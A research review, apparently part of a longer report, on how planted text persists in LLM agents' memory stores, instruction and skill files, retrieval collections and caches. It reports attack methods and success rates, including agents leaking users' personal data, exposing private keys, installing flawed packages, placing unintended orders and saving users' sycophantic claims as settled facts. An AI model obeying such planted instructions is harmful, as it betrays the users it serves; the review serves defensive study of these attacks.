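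Much of the drop in reach between the single-domain and mixed-domain tests was related to subject matter. In mixed sequences with A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 22.3% of later tasks from the targeted domain and 3.5% of those from other domains. The software still loaded planted content for 66.0% of the tasks from other domains. For example, an instruction about bank transfers often reached a session about rental cars, but the agent seldom acted on it there.

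A planted memory can therefore seem weak when measured across all tasks but still work reliably when its subject comes up. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured the second case. An email assistant read one malicious message and then completed up to 100 harmless sessions. The user then raised a sensitive subject such as health or tax, and the attack succeeded if the assistant emailed the user's personal details to the attacker.

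The attacks' success rate was high immediately after planting and did not trend downward over up to 100 sessions. At 100 sessions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 80% with Mem0, 85% with a searchable record of past conversations, 85% with an explicit list of memories and 100% with a running history of everything in the conversation. With GPT-5-mini, it ranged from 15% to 85%. These attacks, too, were carefully prepared for each memory design. Das and colleagues attribute the wide variation in individual results to the order of the harmless sessions. They shuffled that order in 20 repeats with the running history, and 14 reached 100% success while the others were substantially lower.

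Memory systems also merge similar entries, replace old ones and drop those that seem unimportant. *MemPoison* (2026) tested these operations over 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue and found that the attack's success rate remained high under each of them. The attackers had designed their text to survive such processing, so this rate is another upper estimate. Merging lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 93% to 81%.

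### Competition from earlier memories

The memory's contents before the attack mattered more than how many sessions passed afterwards. The next table gives later-task reach in four MemoryDojo settings, with the share of runs reached in brackets. The first two columns are for strengthened texts. The last two probably are too, because Yang and colleagues say the share of runs reached was lower in mixed sequences than in single-domain ones, which is true only when the comparison is with the single-domain results for strengthened texts.

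| Memory system | One domain, planted at the start | One domain, planted midway | Mixed domains, empty memory | Mixed domains, about 50 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% (71.0%) | 31.9% (51.6%) | 8.2% (46.8%) | 4.7% (31.5%) |
| Memora | 29.8% (66.7%) | 23.4% (47.3%) | 8.4% (60.5%) | 5.3% (45.2%) |
| Letta | 46.3% (50.5%) | 6.7% (11.8%) | 14.3% (37.9%) | 0% (0%) |
| Mem0 | 21.0% (39.8%) | 25.0% (38.7%) | 6.4% (32.3%) | 2.6% (21.8%) |
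| Graphiti | 9.3% (30.1%) | 4.5% (10.8%) | 2.7% (25.0%) | 1.5% (12.9%) |

Planting text midway through a sequence of tasks lowered reach in four systems, but later-task reach rose slightly with Mem0. The shares of runs reached in the first two columns are harder to compare, because text planted midway has fewer tasks left in which to succeed.

Planted text lasted longest in Letta, but Letta was also the system most affected by what its memory already held. Its later-task reach fell from 46.3% to 6.7% when the text was planted midway, and from 14.3% to zero when the memory already held about 50 conversations. In the runs with about 50 existing conversations, Letta still stored the text 96.0% of the time but loaded planted content for only 7.9% of later tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories affect what the system promotes to core memory and how it summarises new material.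 Text that arrives early may get a permanent place in core memory, while the same text arriving later may end up in an archive that few searches reach.

In A-MEM and Memora, the earlier, harmless conversations competed with the planted instruction in the search. Its retrieval rate fell from 70.0% to 38.0% in A-MEM and from 74.4% to 44.2% in Memora. Once the instruction was in the context, however, the agent acted on it about as often as before, in roughly 12% of cases.

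Earlier memories can also protect an agent after it retrieves a planted one. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied an agent that answers questions about hospital records and shares one memory among its users. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to make it return one patient's data when someone asked about another. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six correct records, two of them about the patient in question, the success rate fell to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and zero with Llama.

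With GPT-4o-mini, the search tended to return the correct records instead of the planted ones. Llama accepted nearly all the planted records but followed the correct examples, and Sunil and colleagues think this is because those examples established a pattern. The experiment used older models and a single pair of patients, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems. The results are consistent with MemoryDojo's finding that planted text is most likely to work when the memory is almost empty, as a new user's is.

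### A low rate per task can affect many runs

In the sequences with earlier conversations, Memora had a later-task reach of only 5.3%, but the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45.2% of runs. The two figures are compatible because each run offers many opportunities. If the chance of success in one task is p, and tasks are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in n tasks is:

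1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.053, this comes to about 20% for a run with four later tasks and 65% for one with 19. For the mix of run lengths in MemoryDojo, it predicts that the attack would succeed at least once in about 59% of runs. The observed rate was lower, at 45.2%, which means successes were clustered, with several in some runs and none in others.

Successes cluster much more strongly in Letta. With ordinary texts, its later-task reach was 15.3%, and 16.7% of its runs were affected. These figures are so close that the agent must have carried out the aim in most of the later tasks of the affected runs. A-MEM had a later-task reach of 21.0%, but 45.7% of its runs were affected, so its successes were spread more thinly. Which pattern is worse depends on the aim. One wrong bank transfer may be all the attacker wants, whereas a bias towards Alder kettles helps the attacker only if it is repeated.

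### The original entry and its copies

A later search can find copies of the planted instruction as well as the original entry, such as the agent's record of having obeyed it. Systems such as A-MEM, which revise older notes based on new ones, can also copy planted content into those older notes.

Yang and colleagues compared the memory before and after the planting session to identify the original entries. They then sorted every later task for which the system loaded planted content by where that content came from:

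| Memory system | Original only | Original and copies | Copies only | Any copies, strengthened texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3% | 31.7% | 8.0% | 62.8% |
| Memora | 62.4% | 31.1% | 6.6% | 52.3% |
| Letta | 77.3% | 21.0% | 1.7% | 53.5% |
| Mem0 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 0.9% | 46.1% |
| Graphiti | 81.9% | 12.7% | 5.5% | 37.3% |

The first three columns cover ordinary texts. The original was usually the only source, and copies seldom appeared without it. But copies were present in 18% to 40% of these tasks, depending on the system, and deleting only the original entry would not have been enough in those cases. With strengthened texts, the agent obeyed more often and copies became more common in all five systems.

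Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same instruction can make it look like an established requirement. The shares are consistent with this but cannot prove it, because obeying an instruction also produces copies of it. An agent that obeys often will accumulate more copies even if they don't persuade it.

The same loop can occur without an attacker. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent retrieves a faulty record of past work, makes a similar mistake and stores the result, which can then mislead it again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects later behaviour from one that the system also writes into a new rule. It proposes that agents form such rules only when a task needs them and discard them afterwards. That stops a faulty rule from being reused directly, but the agent keeps the records of what it did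 under the rule, which can bring the error back.

An error in memory can also last because it changes what the user asks next. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) tracked errors that researchers had put into memory and distinguished this route from the entry remaining in the store. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, false preferences lasted longest, mainly because they stayed in the store. With OLMo3-7B, false plans lasted longest, and both routes contributed. For example, a false preference for Alder might stay in the notes, while a false plan to refit the kitchen could lead the user to ask about kettles, sockets and worktops, and each question would give the agent a reason to store more about the plan.

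### Zombie Agents

MemoryDojo's agents saw the planted text once. *Zombie Agents*, a February 2026 paper by a separate group (Yang, He and colleagues), tested what happens when agents see it repeatedly. Its agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. They could search the web, read pages and run commands on a computer, and they updated their own memory as they worked.

The experiments had two phases. In the first, the agent did tasks that led it to the attacker's page. In the second, it did 20 unrelated tasks based on real web queries, and the researchers counted how often it carried out the attacker's command. One type of agent had a sliding-window memory, which keeps recent history and drops the oldest part when full, and went through three rounds of exposure. The other type searched a store of 3,000 entries and went through 300.

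Ordinary injections disappeared from the sliding window once newer material filled it. The Zombie Agents text remained in every round because it made the agent return to the attacker's page, and each visit put a fresh copy into the window. If the page went offline, the last copy would presumably drop out too.

Planted text in the search-based memory did not need such renewal, because no size limit forced old entries out. The attacker's difficulty was getting unrelated requests to retrieve it. After the exposure phase, the store held about 240 copies of the planted text, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. These copies made up less than a tenth of the store, but when the software retrieved 50 entries for a task, about 23 of them were malicious.

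These results show what an attacker can achieve by saturating a memory, but they are weak evidence of what a single visit to a page can do. *Zombie Agents* includes two case studies that start from one exposure, a medical assistant that leaks patient data and a shopping assistant that buys from a fraudulent store, but it gives no success rates for them.

The form of the memory again made a large difference. When the agent stored its raw history, the attack succeeded in about 77% of later tasks. The rate was about 12% when a model first turned the history into written reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it condensed the history into lessons for future tasks. This fits the lower insertion rate of Mem0, which also rewrites sessions before storing them. The researchers do not consider summarising a sufficient defence, because an instruction that survives it can become a general rule for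 the agent. Even if the attack succeeded in only 3% of tasks, an agent that did 20 of them would have a 46% chance of carrying out the command at least once, assuming the tasks were independent.

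## Instruction files, skills and notes that agents keep

Many agents keep their notes in ordinary text files instead of a memory database. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes a folder of such files in OpenClaw. One contains remembered facts and commitments, and another is a profile of the user. At the start of a session, the software places the contents of these files before the user's request. However, Dash and colleagues described an OpenClaw agent that reached its memory only through a search tool, so what loads automatically may depend on the version and settings.

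Both the agent and the user can edit these files. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) points out that such agents do not check the files for tampering. If someone alters a configuration file, the agent loads the altered version every time it starts.

Coding agents vary more in what they keep. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares their source code and lists five, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, that carry nothing over between tasks. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has a memory tool that adds notes to the project's instruction file, so a saved note becomes part of the instructions for later sessions. Cline reads its own rule files and those written for its competitors Cursor and Windsurf. A planted rule could therefore survive a switch to another agent that opens the same project.

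Agents also keep skills as files. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a memory, which records what happened, from a skill, which specifies how to act. Text planted in a skill is already in the form of an instruction, so the agent has less reason to question it.

### Files that always load and files that sometimes load

How long a planted instruction keeps affecting an agent depends largely on what makes the software load it. Xie and colleagues compared storage that always loads with storage that loads only under certain conditions, using 486 test cases in online shopping, travel and finance. An agent similar to OpenClaw received the attacker's text in one session and an ordinary request in the next. Averaged over five models, the agent saved the text in 77.4% of cases, loaded it in 86.3% of those, and acted on it in 64.6% of the cases where it loaded. All three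 steps succeeded in 41.9% of cases.

Text in always-loaded storage does not need to rank above other entries in a search, so it can keep its influence until someone edits the file. The entries in *After the Attacker Leaves*, which showed no steady decline, were in such a file.

Conditional storage delivered the text about half the time. In 79.4% of the failures at this stage, the agent had not run a search, so the note was still there for a later session to find. If each of five sessions had an independent 50% chance of loading the note, the chance that at least one did would be 97%. It would be lower for an agent that mostly did unrelated work, because Xie and colleagues used requests that the planted text could affect. Even so, conditional loading may only delay a planted instruction, and a few sessions without signs of the instruction are weak evidence that it is gone.

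Planted text did not always affect the agent after it loaded. Measured across all stages, attacks that planted a false fact succeeded in 73.6% of cases, those that tried to change an action in 35.5%, and those that planted a preference in 6.8%. The stage at which attacks failed also varied by model. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 saved the planted text in only 37.0% of cases but acted on it every time it loaded. Llama-3.1-8B saved it in 96.3% of cases but acted on it in only 39.6% of the cases where it loaded. The overall success rates were fairly close, at 34.6% for GLM-5.1 and 28.4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

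### A planted rule in a trusted file

*Bad Memory* examines what happens when a malicious rule is already in an agent's files. Gadgil and colleagues built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with two models each. The main instruction files loaded automatically. They directed the agent to other files, which it read only if it followed those instructions.

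The researchers wrote three malicious rules into the files themselves. The first, in the always-loaded coding instructions, required new program files to include code that exposed the user's private key, a secret used to log in to other computers. The second, in a file of coding preferences, required the agent to install a software package with known security flaws. The third, in a file on general behaviour, required it to recommend a particular credit card.

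The agent then did an ordinary task, such as writing a search algorithm or giving advice on everyday spending. In the longer tests, it next had an unrelated session and then did a second task like the first. The files carried over from each session to the next. Each row below is based on ten runs.

| Rule | Model | Obeyed in first task | Obeyed in second task | Rule still in files at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
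| Expose a private key | Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Expose a private key | Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Expose a private key | GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Expose a private key | GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Install a flawed package | Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Install a flawed package | Opus 4.7 | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Install a flawed package | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Install a flawed package | GPT-5.5 | 80% | 10% | 100% |
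| Recommend a credit card | Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Recommend a credit card | Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Recommend a credit card | GPT-5.2 | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Recommend a credit card | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Models sometimes refused to follow a rule but left it in the file. Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but the rule was still there after all ten runs. When it noticed the credit card rule, it typically warned the user and offered to delete the lines instead of deleting them. That respects the user's control over the files, but it leaves the rule for the next session, which might use a weaker model. Gadgil and colleagues give the example of a user who switches to a cheaper model when close to a usage limit. The Codex models more often replaced the rule about the key with a security rule of their own.

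Some of the changes between tasks are misleading. Haiku and GPT-5.5 seem to recover from the package rule, but Haiku skipped the second installation because the flawed package was already there, and GPT-5.5 did the same. With the key rule, Haiku became more compliant in the second task. It had put the malicious code into a program file during the first task, and when it found that code in the project, it was less likely to treat it as suspicious. Deleting the rule at that point would still have left the code as an example for the agent to copy.

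GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it did not recognise the rule as malicious either. In one documented case, it left the installation to the user and moved the rule from a file it read only sometimes to the main instruction file, which loads in every session.

The researchers also planted different rules one after another. Opus obeyed the package rule in 70% of runs when it came first and in none when it followed the key rule. For GPT-5.5, the rate fell from 50% to zero. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that an obviously malicious rule made these models more suspicious of what followed. Across all pairings, Opus had the lowest average rate of obeying (18.3%) and the highest rate of keeping both rules in its files (93.3%).

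Each row covers only ten runs, so small differences mean little. For example, Haiku obeyed the key rule in 60% of runs here but in 80% in a separate one-session test, under what should have been the same conditions. The study also cannot show whether always-loaded files are more dangerous than the others, because each rule was in a different file.

### Why web text seldom got into these files

Gadgil and colleagues reported in *Bad Memory* that outside content rarely made the agents overwrite their trusted files. Pulipaka and colleagues, by contrast, got GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to save nearly all planted claims about the user through a memory tool. The size of the difference is unknown because *Bad Memory* bases its finding on preliminary attempts and gives no figures for them.

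The quality of the attack text probably explains much of this difference. Pulipaka and colleagues refined their text through an automated search, and a simpler attack seldom worked on the same two models. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in agents that keep memory in plain files. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved nothing from handwritten attacks but saved between 52% and 96% of the false memories in machine-generated ones, so keeping memory in plain files does not by itself prevent these attacks. Gadgil and colleagues say only that their attempts did not trivially succeed, and a more refined attack might have worked.

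The attackers were also asking for different changes. A memory tool exists to add facts about the user, so adding one more looks routine. Rewriting a project's rules is a bigger step, and Gadgil and colleagues suspect that the agents treat those files as more privileged. The behaviour file in their workspace told the agent to save anything useful at once, without asking and even if the user had never said it. If the early attempts used the same file, the agents' reluctance must have come from the models or the products, not from the workspace's instructions.

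GPT-5.5 is the only model in both studies, and the software around it was different. Changing that software alone had brought its insertion rate close to zero, so a high rate with a ChatGPT-style memory tool is weak evidence about Codex.

Finally, the user's request matters. In MemHarmBench, Claude Code retained most of the planted rules, but the user had asked it to adopt a convention from the altered file. People also copy instruction files from public repositories into their own projects. If a copied file contains a planted rule, the user has installed it, and the attacker does not have to persuade the agent to write anything.

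None of these studies tested the same refined text on both a memory tool and an instruction file in one product, which would directly distinguish between the explanations.

### False claims that agents save without an attacker

An agent can also save bad guidance to its files when nobody is attacking it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users too readily. In one example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and describes a method for keeping everything. The agent records the method in the user's profile. In a later session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

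The researchers ran the benchmark's 1,600 tasks with 16 models in both Hermes and OpenClaw. In each task, the user makes a doubtful claim during a five-turn chat, then asks three neutral questions in a new session. Another model judges whether the answers still rely on the claim. A run fails a judgment if any of its three answers fails it, and the failure rate is the average over four such judgments.

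The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. The second figure is high because a model may side with the claim even without a note. Saving the claim may not explain the whole gap, since an agent that readily accepts a claim may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points between runs of the same task, and it appeared in all 32 combinations of model and agent.

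The agent's notes often stated a claim more strongly than the user had. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim as a settled preference, a fact or a standard procedure, and in 25.0% the note omitted its source. An agent reading such a note in a later session has no way to tell whether the claim was an opinion or something the agent had checked. The researchers tested only claims made by users, but a claim from a web page would be just as hard to trace if the agent recorded it in the same way.

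Wording strongly affected what the agents saved. OpenClaw saved 77% of claims when they were worded as a repeatable method and 7% when the same claims were worded as a personal opinion. Saved claims also affected answers on other subjects. When the later questions came from a different field, the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

Newer models failed less often overall. In Hermes, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6-Sol. But saving a claim still made failure more likely. The newest models in four families failed 40.8% of the time with a saved claim and 16.8% without one. Their predecessors' rates were 75.9% and 47.3%, so the gap narrowed only from about 29 points to 24.

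Asking the agent to fix its notes helped, but often did not remove the claim. With the model MiniMax-M3, two turns of such requests lowered the failure rate to about that of runs with no saved claim, but about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes.

### Records of past successes

Some agents store a record of each task they complete and consult the records of similar tasks when they start a new one. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) planted false records of success in DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source project MetaGPT, running on GPT-4o. The records presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, as methods that had worked.

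The store held 110 records, of which 10 were planted. The researchers made 12 ordinary requests. For each one, the agent looked up the three closest records by wording and the three closest by meaning, and combined the results. Of the 48 records it retrieved, 23 (47.9%) were planted, about five times their 9% share of the store. The researchers had worded the planted records to resemble common requests, and a record needed to match by only one of the two methods.

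Srivastava and He conclude that the agent goes on to adopt the unsafe shortcuts, but their figure is for retrieval and they give no rate for later actions. The attack also requires the agent to run code that it finds in a document, and that code builds the store, including the 100 harmless records. An agent that only reads web pages would not be exposed in this way.

The effect could still last. The agent stores a record of each task it judges successful, so any shortcut it had copied would go back into the store.

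### From records to skills

Other systems turn records of past work into skills. A planted pattern then becomes part of the procedure, so the agent no longer has to find the right record for it to take effect. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*. SkillClaw builds skills from many users' sessions and shares the skills with all of those users. Trace2Skill uses separate models to analyse successful and failed tasks, then merges their findings.

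The attacker in this study could contribute records but could not edit a skill. Three of every 30 records were malicious. Each presented an unwanted step, such as turning off a safety check, as the reason a task had succeeded or as the missing step that would have prevented a failure. The unwanted step appeared in the finished skill in 546 of 600 trials with SkillClaw (91.0%) and 369 of 600 with Trace2Skill (61.5%).

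The number of malicious records mattered more than their proportion. In a smaller test, three malicious records among 100 succeeded in 22 of 25 trials, while a single record was much less effective. These systems look for recurring patterns and may ignore a single odd case. One planted web page would therefore be a poor way to change a shared skill, unless it affected several sessions that each contributed a record.

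Chen and colleagues checked the text of the skills but did not run them, so the rates do not show how often an agent would carry out the unwanted step. They also switched off two optional quality checks in SkillClaw, though neither verifies where a record came from.

Patterns can also spread from one skill to another. *EVOMAL* (2026) describes coding agents that look up existing skills before writing a new one. An agent that reads a planted skill may copy part of it into the new one, which it then stores and looks up for later tasks. The new skill has a different name, and its author is the agent itself, so neither detail shows where the pattern came from.

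### Files that one skill leaves for another

Agents also leave behind ordinary work files, such as spreadsheets, databases and summaries, which people don't usually think of as memory. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such files can carry an attack from one session to the next. One malicious skill influences a file in the first session, and a second malicious skill uses that file in a new session that has no record of the earlier conversation.

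The researchers ran 270 cases with each of seven models in Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. The harmful outcome occurred in 46.7% to 77.4% of cases, depending on the model. In 35.6% to 61.1% of cases, it occurred through the intended file, with both skills contributing. In 53.0% of all runs, the agent completed the user's task and also achieved the attacker's aim, so a completed task did not mean the attack had failed.

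Attacks that put false evidence in the file completed the whole chain more often than attacks that left instructions there (61.0% of runs, compared with 49.5%). In one scenario, the first skill records a customer's problem as resolved when there is only a workaround, and the agent later repeats this in a list of answers for customers. Xie and colleagues had also found that false facts were more effective than planted actions.

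In this study, starting a new conversation does not remove the contamination, which appeared in all ten file formats the researchers tried. But the attacker controls both skills, which is much more than a stranger with a web page could do. The results do not show how often a harmless second skill would act on a contaminated file.

A malicious skill may keep influencing an agent after the user uninstalls it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that a skill can write into the instruction files an agent reads at startup, and that the agent cannot distinguish such an entry from one the user wrote. Uninstalling the skill does not remove the entry, so the user also has to check those files.

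## Search collections and caches of stored answers

A memory store or an instruction file usually belongs to one user or one project, while a search collection often serves everyone who uses an assistant. Text planted in a search collection is already stored when the first user arrives, so no agent has to save it.

### How a passage gets from the collection to the answer

Engineers call this way of answering questions retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software first splits each document into short passages, for example of about 100 words. For embedding search, a model called an encoder then turns each passage into a list of numbers, which the software keeps in an index. When a user asks a question, the software encodes it in the same way and scores each passage Tᵢ by its similarity to the question Q:

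S(Q, Tᵢ) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, which may be the same model, and Sim measures how close two lists of numbers are. The highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, go into the language model's context with the question, and the language model writes its answer from them.

Correcting the kettle page does not change the passage stored in a retailer's collection. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* that a retrieval system can answer from a stored passage without requesting the page again. The old line stays in use until someone deletes the page's passages from the index, or collects the page again and replaces them.

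### PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, showed how few planted texts an attacker needs. They chose 100 factual questions for each of three collections, picked a false answer to each question, and planted five texts in support of it. An attack succeeded if the false answer appeared in the model's reply. These are the results with Google's PaLM 2:

| Collection | Texts already in it | Planted per question | Attack success rate |
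|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 5 | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 5 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web documents) | 8,841,823 | 5 | 91% |

The attacker in these tests could not read the collection or query the model or the encoders, but knew the question in advance and could add texts to the collection. Zou and colleagues assumed this access and suggested ways to get it, such as editing Wikipedia or running a website whose pages the maintainer adds to the collection.

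A planted text works only if the search returns it and it leads the model to the false answer. On the Natural Questions dataset, texts written only to match the question filled the search results but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Texts that only made the false claim produced the false answer 69% of the time, and the search returned about half of them.

Planted instructions also did worse than the full attack on Natural Questions, succeeding in 62% of cases, but the search returned fewer of them. On HotpotQA, where the search returned nearly all the texts of both kinds, instructions succeeded in 93% of cases and the full attack in 99%. Much of the apparent advantage of false claims over instructions therefore arose because the search returned the false claims more often.

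*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on agents that look up stored examples or passages before acting. The planted entries were meant to be retrieved only when a request contained a trigger phrase. The researchers called this a backdoor, although the attack involves no training. They planted 20 entries in a driving agent's memory of about 23,000, four in a question-answering agent's collection of 10,000 passages, and two in a hospital-records agent's memory of 700.

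When the trigger was present, every retrieved entry was planted in 81.2% of cases on average, and the attacker's intended outcome occurred in 62.6%. Requests without the trigger were almost unaffected.

The 62.6% probably includes mistakes that the agents would have made anyway. In one test, the question-answering agent retrieved a competing attack's entries in 1.2% of cases and never took the intended action, yet that attack scored 45.1% on the same measure of outcomes. The agent answered only 51% of questions correctly without an attack.

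AgentPoison also assumes that the attacker can write to the store and knows the encoder, though triggers often worked on other encoders too. The attack needs the trigger to appear in the user's own request. Someone who only publishes a web page can't normally meet these conditions, so the results are better evidence about tampered stores than about planted web pages.

### One planted text among honest ones

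In PoisonedRAG, the software retrieved five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the model often saw only planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested a version of CorruptRAG on four systems built around GPT-5-mini. The planted text described sources with the correct answer as out of date.

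Korn used 921 questions from Natural Questions for which the search had already found a correct passage, so the model normally had accurate evidence as well as the planted text. The simplest system, which searches once and answers from ten passages, gave the false answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly before the attack. A recursive language model, which uses code to work through a larger body of text in pieces, gave the false answer to 24.4% of those it had answered correctly. Both systems had answered about 92% of questions correctly when the collection contained no planted text.

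For three of the four systems, most of CorruptRAG's advantage over a plainly written false passage came from its argument rather than from how well it matched the search. A better search index would therefore remove only part of the problem. Having models debate the passages did not solve it either. Korn's version of such a system failed to answer 41.4% of questions even with a clean collection, although it differed from the original design in ways that may have worsened its results.

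In *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), GPT-5-mini mostly declined to answer under five kinds of poisoning attack, while open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 often repeated the planted answer. Korn also tested GPT-5-mini and got a very different result, so the difference must come from the attacks or the rest of the setup, and neither result describes GPT-5-mini in general.

### Searching the live web

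An agent that searches the live web has no fixed collection, and an attacker can't know exactly what it will search for. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) explains why this offers less protection than one might expect. Deep-research agents run many searches on a question and write a report from what they find. On subjects such as medicine, personal finance and shopping, they often rely on a few pages where anyone can post.

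The researchers asked 176 questions in 11 groups of related topics. Sites with user-written content supplied 17% to 23% of the addresses that three open systems retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research. So a comment on one frequently retrieved page could reach people who ask different questions about kettles. These percentages measure exposure, and an agent may still ignore the comment.

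*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests whether agents endorse claims on planted pages. It covers 44 tasks and newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The researchers wrote the planted pages to match the depth and credibility of real search results, but presented them in a closed test environment, so the tests don't show whether a real search engine would rank such pages highly enough for an agent to find them.

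### Saved copies of pages

The service that fetches pages for an agent may still have a copy of a page after the page is changed or deleted. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues measured how long commercial services use these copies. They put pages containing unique codes on their own websites and asked a service about one, which made it fetch the page. They then changed the page and asked again. The code in the answer showed which version the service had used, and the website's log showed whether it had fetched the page again.

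OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's questions from copies fetched for another customer. The researchers also asked the services for publicly available numbers that rise every few seconds or minutes, such as the length of a blockchain, and measured how far behind the answers were.

| Service, through its developer interface | When a changed page reached answers | Typical delay for public figures |
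|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From about 30 minutes | About 1 hour |
| xAI | After a day or more | About 8 hours |
| Anthropic | After a day or more | About 11 hours |
| Google | Not measured | Almost none |

About 60% of OpenAI's follow-up answers still gave the old version of a page even though the service had just fetched the new one. The researchers tentatively suggest that OpenAI answers from its stored copy and uses the new fetch to update that copy for the next question. Asking about a page repeatedly did not make OpenAI or xAI keep a copy longer, so a popular page's old version should not last longer than an obscure one's.

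Website owners have little control over these delays. A site can send a Cache-Control header, a standard label for how long others may reuse a copy. OpenAI and xAI ignored it in every test. In mid-October, Anthropic began to respect the strictest setting, which forbids storage, on the researchers' own pages. But for one public page with that setting, it answered questions from a copy more than ten days old. In a test of 90 frequently changing homepages, 7% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than a week old.

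The consumer apps varied more. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat reused a page across separate accounts in all three trials, Gemini reused it only within the same account, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched it again every time.

If a shop removes the Alder line from its page, some assistants could keep reading it for hours or days, including assistants whose users never saw the original. A line added after a service has copied the page takes just as long to reach that service's answers. The pages in this study contained harmless codes, so the results show how long old text remains in use, but not how often agents obey instructions in it.

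### Stored answers to similar questions

A cache of finished answers compares each new question with the questions it has stored. If the similarity passes a threshold, the user gets the old answer. Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba offer such caches to companies that build assistants.

A model that retrieves a planted passage can still reject it, but an answer cache returns the stored text directly to the user, as Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Similarity Is Not Validity*.

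There are few published measurements of answer-cache poisoning. In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked the caches of the three cloud providers as an ordinary user would. They sent a question that resembled a common one but led the model to give a misleading answer, which the cache then stored. Users who later asked the common question received the planted answer in 82% of attempts on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba. In GPTCache, an open-source answer cache, 95.7% of reworded versions of the target questions also returned the planted answer when the attacker had no inside knowledge of the cache.

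In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate. The cache returned the attacker's entry for a different question in 86% of cases. They also attacked a cache that stores an agent's plans and tool calls. There the rate was 90.6%, and in a case study a financial agent placed an order its user had not intended.

In both studies, the attacker was a user who sent questions to the service. Neither study measured how often an answer based on a planted web page enters a cache and reaches other people.

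A cache's settings determine how long it keeps an answer. By default, Alibaba deletes an entry after ten seconds, however often people use it. Wu and colleagues applied the same limit to AWS and Azure, which have no default, so their attacker had to keep sending the question to maintain the effect. Such an attack could mislead many people while a subject is in the news, but its influence is not permanent.

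By default, GPTCache holds 1,000 entries and removes old ones to make room. The simulated service in the study had 500 users, who together sent about two requests a second. If every request added an entry and the cache removed the oldest first, a planted answer would last about 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. It would last longer on a service with fewer requests. GPTCache can instead remove the entry that has gone unused for longest, and a planted answer to a popular question could then stay indefinitely.

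Operators have a financial reason to keep answers longer. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a cache for web-search answers that weighs the risk that an answer is out of date. In a simulation with a 24-hour window, the cache avoided 98.4% of searches and had a stale-answer rate of 3.3%. Such a cache can limit how long a wrong answer remains in use after its source is corrected, but it does not help while the source is still wrong.

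*Cache Me Catch You* reported cache flaws to the makers of six open-source systems for running models. All six acknowledged the flaws, and vLLM, GPTCache and AIBrix adopted mitigations. *LaCache* (2026) reports a defence that reduced the hit rate of one version of Wu and colleagues' attack to zero.

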